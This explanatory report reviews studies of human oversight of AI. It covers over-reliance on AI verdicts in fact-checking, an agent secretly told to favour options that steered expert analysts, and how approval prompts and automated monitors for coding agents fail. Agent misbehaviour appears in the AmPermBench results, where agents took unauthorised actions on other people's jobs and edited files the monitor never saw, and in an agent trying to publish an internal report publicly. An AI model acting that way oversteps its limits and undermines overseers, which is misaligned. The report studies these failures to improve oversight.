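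Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection, through tiredness or less time per patient. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so it could not show whether detection would have fallen anyway. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would also happen if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

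After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Pooled results from 20 randomised trials suggest that AI should have raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. The drop was not statistically significant after adjustment, but if doctors had only become worse at working without AI, the rate with it should have been at least as high as before. Either the patients or working conditions had changed, or the doctors were searching less carefully even when the AI was on.

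If the decline was real, it may also have led those randomised trials to overstate the AI's benefit. They compare procedures with AI to procedures without it, often by the same doctors, and using the AI may have made those doctors worse at working without it.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The difference matters because a doctor could presumably drop a new habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested a similar explanation in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which responded to the study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. This is harmful only if they may have to work without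 the tool. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The study counted procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

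| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before having it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and all of them had gained months of practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have done worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether.

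A Japanese study is evidence against that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a single hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Some procedures there also had AI while others did not, but detection without AI did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 doctors and was not randomised. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

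The Polish result is therefore a reason to check for a loss of skill, but not good evidence that AI generally causes one. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and regularly switch the AI off for a period. A hospital that measured only performance with AI would not notice its doctors getting worse at detection without it until the system failed.

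## What happens when people judge AI output with an AI's help?

People who judge the output of language models seldom learn whether they were right, whereas radiologists eventually learn which cancers they missed. Developers use these judgements to train and test the models, so if reviewers accept false statements that sound convincing, training may reward the models for producing more of them. Many answers also take a long time to check, so developers have tried giving reviewers an AI assistant.

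In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by other models. As with any monitor, reducing its misses meant accepting more false alarms. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. If only accuracy matters, that is an argument for leaving the person out. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for a way for people and an AI to judge better together than either did alone.

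### Sending people only the uncertain cases

The researchers chose fact-checking, where they could establish the right answers. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each of 1,918 sentences from real answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. Then 475 people recruited online judged the sentences using ordinary web research and were right 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote among the people who judged the same sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%.

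The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with this verdict.

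When the AI's confidence was low, its accuracy fell more than people's did on the same sentences. So the researchers accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. People were right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The gain is small because people judged only about 15% of the sentences, so doing 10.8 points better on those adds about 1.6 points overall. Even perfect human judgments would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences where the AI's confidence was high, which nobody checks under this rule. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be somewhat smaller.

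### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

It was unclear whether the AI could also help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. It was less accurate on these sentences than people were, and its 60.5% accuracy was below the crossover reliability of about 70% that Wickens and Dixon estimated. But it had also searched the web and collected quotations, which might be useful even when its verdict was wrong.

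The researchers divided new participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without AI. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as the search results, the selected quotations, the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence figure. The table shows how often individual people were right in three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
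|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 71.3% in the table matches the earlier majority-vote figure by coincidence.)

Over-reliance means following an AI's wrong judgement when the person would have done better alone. The last row shows a lot of it. On the sentences the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 61.5% of the time, while people who saw its reasoning and verdicts were right only about 45% of the time. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped almost as much on the sentences it got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden both effects.

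People who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure also did significantly worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The instructions and the display both warned people that the AI could be wrong. In repeats of some conditions, people could earn a bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

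People who saw only quotations and search results did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. They still had to decide what the quotations implied. The quotations may also be sound even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, so these people were not necessarily resisting bad evidence. Search results without selected quotations made little difference, with 68.7% accuracy. This suggests that the AI's selection was useful, though the difference between the groups with and without quotations could be due to chance.

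One group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. People shown this small "debate" did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than without AI. They may have ignored the debate. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

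None of the displays saved time. People took longer over each sentence with every kind of help, and longest with search results alone.

Showing people the AI's verdict is sometimes better than hiding it. Compared with quotations alone, adding the reasoning and verdicts gained about 7 points where the AI was right and lost about 19 where it was wrong. If those effects were the same for other sentences, adding them would help once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Some of the fuller displays did work better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI alone was more accurate than assisted people on those sentences, so the researchers did better by accepting its verdict.

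### The benefit disappeared with practice

The evidence that quotations help is much weaker than the evidence that reasoning and verdicts can mislead. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, and it was one of nine comparisons with the same unaided group. Even if none of the nine displays had any effect, at least one difference that large would appear roughly one time in five. The over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts had a p-value below 0.001, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

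The researchers then gave the quotations to 264 people, many of whom could have taken part before. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5% of the time. Combining the majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, the best result in the study. But the comparison figure of 89.3% came from unaided people in the first round, who had less practice at the task.

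Practice mattered in a later round, where unaided people got 74.1% of the uncertain sentences right, nearly as many as the earlier group had with quotations. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which added the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence figures, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. When the researchers used majority votes for the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided people, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the fullest display.

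People with practice had probably become better at finding evidence themselves, so the AI's searches helped them less, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. An organisation that tests an assistant only once, on new reviewers, might keep using it after it starts doing harm.

### Routing on a wider range of tasks

Routing worked for fact-checking because the AI's confidence was informative and people were fairly good at the task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a project that Rishub Jain also led. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required specialist knowledge or reading a long document, and others asked whether a person or an AI was being deceptive. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers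 left out 300 questions on which the AI was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them.

On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority votes 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone, or about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is consistent with no gain.

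People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, but the actual routing rules produced less than a twentieth of that gain. If the 8.9% also holds for the test questions, the AI was right and people wrong on about 28%. Handing a random question to people would then be about three times as likely to lose a correct answer as to gain one, so a routing rule has to be very good at identifying the AI's mistakes.

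On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI monitor to call in a person when it might be missing sabotage.

The deception questions also showed the most useful differences between people and the AI. In one set, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better with technical threats. In another, which tests whether a monitor can detect sabotage by AI agents, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A better routing signal could in principle use these differences. Xu and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it is confidently wrong.

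They also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised individual accuracy on 122 test questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People also tended to favour the AI's first suggestion, even when its second was correct.

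Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But where the AI was wrong, people with AI suggestions did no worse than unaided people. The overall figures therefore show that the suggestions gave people little help in catching the AI's mistakes, not that people over-relied on the AI in the sense used for the DeepMind study. As with CriticGPT, people were about as accurate as the AI helping them.

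For the other kind of help, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, asked people the ones it was unsure of, and combined the answers. This worked for some factual questions and for questions about long documents, but the combined answer was wrong on all 17 deception questions. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI might ask people to check the advice but never ask them whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Over all 122 questions, majority votes were right 29.5% of the time with this help and 35.2% without it.

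The participants had no special expertise, and many of the questions were meant for experts. Specialists might have caught more of the AI's errors, but stronger models would probably leave fewer to catch.

### Recommendations linked to court files

A trial with law students had a more encouraging result. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, usually because the person being sued has not responded. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32%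 had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first.

The researchers worked with lawyers and judges from the court to build an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement. It links every recommendation to highlighted passages or tables in the case files, which average about 55 pages. The reviewer has to decide whether the AI has read the files correctly. The files come from companies that buy debts, so the study does not test whether reviewers can catch a language model's errors in the files themselves.

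In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by as much as 62% and time by as much as 34%. The students may still have followed some wrong recommendations, but because they were more accurate overall, the assistant must have prevented more errors than it caused.

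These students saw verdicts together with evidence, a combination that had caused over-reliance in the DeepMind study. The result was probably better partly because Worledge and colleagues did not limit their study to cases the AI was unsure about. The DeepMind displays covered sentences that the AI judged wrongly about 40% of the time, and verdicts help more when they are usually right. The evidence may also have been easier to check. A student could open the highlighted passage and see whether a payment date matched the complaint, while a genuine quotation from a website may still be misleading or incomplete.

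The study compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it can't show whether the students would have done as well with the highlighted passages alone. The students also had more time than court staff. An attorney with four minutes might gain more from the assistant because it saves searching, but might also check fewer of its citations.

### Choices with no single right answer

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they know which answers are wrong, but experts also make many choices with several reasonable options. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, examined how an AI agent affects such choices.

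Fifty analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect from data worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They had to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They made four choices about the analysis, each with two defensible options (listed in Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

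According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about half the time. This means roughly 72% of the choices would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently.

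Many of the analysts probably started with no opinion. In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also changed minds, as analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

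A coin flip also set the agent's preference about the final recommendation, but that preference had a smaller direct effect, which was not statistically significant. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its preferences on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

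When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation therefore can't tell how independent its reviewers are just by asking them to explain their decisions.

These results measure deference, not error. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and it may have been sensible for an analyst new to farming data. The agent may also have improved the work in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI, compared with 6% with it. If that is right, the agent prevented many errors while also settling most of the judgement calls.

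Deference still matters for oversight, because a signature on a report is supposed to show that someone has judged it independently. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Twenty analysts who used it could reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm one another, when most had followed the same advice. A reviewer looking for mistakes would not notice this, because neither option is a mistake.

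The 86% figure is probably a poor estimate of how often experts defer in ordinary work. The researchers told the agent to take sides, used a single task with invented data and chose analysts who were new to the subject. Almost a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. But random assignment makes it very unlikely that the analysts just happened to share the agent's preferences.

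### What kind of help should reviewers get?

KIberblick reports that the Anthropic researchers suggest having agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the person's view first. The debate display in the DeepMind study, which was similar to the first suggestion, left people about as accurate as they had been alone. That is disappointing for a factual question, because people failed to use the AI's useful information. But when both options are defensible, an organisation may want a display that leaves the person's judgement unchanged. The trial did not test either suggestion.

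For factual questions, the most promising help does most of the searching for reviewers and gives them evidence they can check, such as a quotation or a highlighted passage. The court study offers the better support for the idea that this can improve people's work, although its assistant also gave recommendations. Support for showing evidence without a verdict comes mainly from one experiment with inexperienced people, and the benefit disappeared as they gained practice. Showing only the evidence is a reasonable way to start with new reviewers on cases the AI is unsure about, as long as someone keeps measuring whether it helps.

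Sending people only the cases where the AI is uncertain can also help, but so far the clear gain comes from a single fact-checking task. There is stronger evidence against showing reviewers the AI's full reasoning and verdict on those cases. Doing so made inexperienced people much worse at judging cases where the AI was wrong, even when they had a financial reason to be careful, and the fullest display lowered the overall accuracy of practised people. A developer who wants to use an AI's confidence to choose which cases people review should first check that it is lower when the AI is wrong, particularly on attempts at deception.

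## How well do people review the actions of AI agents?

The usual safeguard for coding agents has been the approval prompt, which requires a developer to judge each command before it runs. The developer may face hundreds of commands a day, often in the middle of other work. A fact-checker, by contrast, can spend minutes on a sentence, and someone can still correct a wrong verdict later.

### A prompt before every action

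An approval prompt before every action is in effect a monitor whose threshold is so low that it flags nearly everything. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both close to 100%, its d′ is about zero, and its positive predictive value is the base rate. In the example of 100,000 actions, the user would get about 100,000 flags instead of 1,088. Checking them at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours.

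Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and suspects that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show whether they do. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so users probably refuse far more actions than are dangerous. They might be refusing all the dangerous actions and some clumsy ones, or refusing 3% of actions more or less at random. Override rates for drug warnings are ambiguous in the same way.

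By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without an approval prompt. Sixty-two percent had turned off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

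Some users who stop approving each step watch the agent instead. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, found that those who watch and interrupt review approval requests less closely. This may be a reasonable trade-off, because someone following the work knows more than an approval request can show, but they can't interrupt a deletion that takes half a second.

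### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they do not approve everything reflexively. Users see a plan before the work starts, when changing course is easy, and they may reject it because they would prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. A plan also gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most prompts in real products show a single line with the raw command, which gives reviewers the least.

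Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much reviewers' judgments depend on the information they have. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

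Each volunteer used one of four displays. The d′ values below are calculated from the group totals.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
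| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 s |

With more information, reviewers became more suspicious of every request and somewhat better at telling which ones were unsafe. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as they did with the short description. At that pace, a developer who gets 200 prompts a day would spend nearly two hours reviewing them.

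### One dangerous command among many

Half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, so the reviewers had good reason to look closely. Anthropic tested people in a situation more like ordinary work. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

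The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Tiredness is the obvious explanation for the fall, but people may also have been learning the base rate. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another, as in the cry-wolf effect. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Whatever the cause, testers were letting nearly all the dangerous commands through by that stage.

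Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands the testers refused, so their d′ is unknown. If they refused 3%, as users of the real product did, their d′ was about 0.8 overall and about 0.2 after 50 prompts, when they would have been barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. Auto mode's d′ would be about 3.9, based on its 89% detection rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured earlier on 10,000 real actions by its own staff.

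The study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command wiped a disk. Each of them saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the results whether a few careful people catch most dangerous commands or everyone catches a few. Developers guarding their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better to match auto mode's 89%, and many developers have already turned the prompts off. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on the results in August 2026, agreed that people can't approve actions every few steps and stay careful, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through.

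### Would a person catch what the monitor misses?

An organisation might have a person approve whatever the monitor allows, hoping to benefit from both checks. Going by Anthropic's figures, this would have stopped six more commands in the study, the ones that the testers refused and auto mode allowed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
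|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. Auto mode and the testers together stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only six of the 116 it missed. At the 14.6% rate, they would have stopped about 17 of those 116, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Some commands were apparently harder for both the testers and auto mode to catch, so a formula that assumes their errors are independent would overstate how much the person adds.

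In the example of 100,000 actions, the monitor lets 11 dangerous ones through. A person who reviewed 98,912 actions and caught 5% of these 11 would stop, on average, about half of one dangerous action. If they also refused 3% of the harmless actions, they would hold up nearly 3,000.

But the testers saw every prompt, and no monitor had screened the commands first. People might look even less carefully if they knew that a monitor had already passed an action, as the complacency experiments suggest, or more carefully if they saw only a handful of prompts a day. Because there were only six refusals, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even at 11%, a person approving every action would be a poor second check.

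### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, judging how much harm the agent did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The rate for auto mode was 2.4%, and the gap appeared at every level of severity.

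This avoids the artificiality of the tester study, but users chose which mode to work in. Users who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. New users, who approve more actions by hand, may also give the agent vaguer instructions.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose serious harm occurs in six of every 10,000 sessions in both modes. Per 10,000 sessions, the safety systems flag 100 in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, including all the harmful ones, perhaps because blocked actions also trigger flags. The harm rates among flagged sessions would then be 6% and 2.4%, much like the result of Anthropic's comparison. Randomly assigning users to one mode or the other and counting harm across all their sessions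 would show whether either mode is safer.

### Knowing what the user meant

An independent test of auto mode found a far higher miss rate, 81%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests like those engineers make when tidying up shared systems, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each request came with a strict list of what the agent was allowed to touch, alongside very similar items belonging to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

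Part of the explanation is that auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review and undo such edits later. In the test, the agent often could not find the usual command for a job and edited the file that recorded the jobs instead. The monitor never received these edits.

| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
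| Actions the monitor checked | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits it did not check | 0 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The first row is more worrying because, even among the actions it checked, auto mode blocked authorised and unauthorised ones about equally often, so its d′ was roughly zero. Results varied between tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of the unauthorised actions and 11% of the authorised ones. When the agent was restarting services, auto mode blocked many legitimate commands, which the agent then retried one at a time, increasing the number of false alarms.

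The same product caught 89% of dangerous commands in the tester study but 19% in AmPermBench because the tests used different kinds of commands. Those in the tester study were clearly dangerous, while those in AmPermBench were dangerous only if the job or file belonged to someone else, which the monitor has little way to determine. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also hides the results of the agent's commands, including the list showing who owns each job, because they may contain planted instructions from an attacker.

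Anthropic found a milder form of this weakness in its own earlier test of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

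Ji and colleagues point out that their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They ran one agent model once on each request, in simulated systems. A language model judged the results and agreed with a human in 44 of 50 sampled cases. They tested the April 2026 version of the monitor, and Anthropic has since given it more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

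The benchmark did not include people, but it suggests where they could help. Users know which jobs and branches are theirs and what they meant by "stale". The testers lacked this advantage because they worked in an unfamiliar environment with no colleagues' files to recognise. Their 5% may therefore underestimate how often users who read the prompt could catch actions that are dangerous only because of whom they affect.

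### Calling a person when the agent is stuck

Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the starting mode for Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Approval prompts return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, unless the agent asks the user something before then. If no user is present, the program stops.

This rule produces few needless escalations. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three false blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions, and 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions to accumulate. In practice, false blocks come in runs, as they did when the agent kept trying to restart a service. Even so, an escalation gives the person called good reason to think something unusual is happening, unlike an ordinary approval prompt.

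But only blocks trigger the rule. The user can decide whether a block was right and stop an agent that keeps looking for a way around one, but isn't alerted when the monitor wrongly allows an action. In the tester study, the user would have seen none of the 116 commands that auto mode missed unless something else had triggered an escalation.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on how people judge the cases a monitor sends them. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions. Another saw only the ten that a model had escalated, which included all seven that went too far.

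Escalated actions were bad 70% of the time, compared with 39% for actions in the first group, so people behind the monitor had more reason to refuse. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, while people who saw everything blocked 59.6%. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people were more careful when they got fewer prompts and a larger share of them were justified. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked each time. They blocked only about 40% of the bad actions, although they saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18.

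Many of the unrequested actions were mild, such as adding $12 travel insurance or calling the airport to confirm a flight. People who approved them may simply have liked the idea. The result is better evidence of how readily people go along with an assistant than of whether they would let it do something destructive, such as wiping a disk.

### Checking code that has passed its tests

Users are meant to review the file edits that auto mode leaves unchecked after they are made. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment on this kind of review. The researchers asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests did not detect. In those last two tasks,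 the tests were in effect a monitor that missed a problem. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 undetected faults, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond running the tests, but in only 40 did they check something connected to the task's particular requirements. Their checks produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases. In five of those 35 they did not realise what the evidence meant, like the operators in the space capsule experiments who opened the right reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

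For example, one fault made a billing program ignore refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to "check the code" would reveal it, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would immediately see that the balance was not zero.

Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have been a poor way to find missed faults. Programming skill was a better indicator, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the undetected faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

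The study also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Overall, participants did no better after seeing one than before. They fixed 12 of 24 undetected faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could mean that a failure makes people more careful only until the next success, but the evidence is weak because only six people were in the second situation. Also, if the effect had simply worn off, detection should have returned to the 39% seen among people who had not yet met a failure, not dropped to 9%.

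Programmers caught 39% of what their tests missed, while Anthropic's testers caught 5% of what auto mode missed. The programmers had several minutes for each task and a clear statement of what the code should do, and a third of their tasks contained faults that no test would reveal. Reviewing finished work may be a better use of people's time than approving commands one by one, but only where the work can be undone. Developers could also do more of this review, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of them log or audit what their agents did.

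### Replace the reviewer or support them?

Anthropic argues that automated checks should be compared with what users actually do, not with an ideal reviewer. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command. For everyone else, it expects automated monitoring, which isn't subject to fatigue, to prevent more harm and let the agent work for longer. It describes an incident in which its own agent, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

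Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also observe that approvers get tired, but they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing away the abilities it requires. People who delegate the work get less practice at it, lose track of what the agent is doing, and are least prepared when they have to step in. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without careful review. The paper calls on developers to treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

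Some of their remedies change the product, for example by having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, or by letting the agent finish a unit of work before people review it. Others change the job by adding breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They doubt that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely either.

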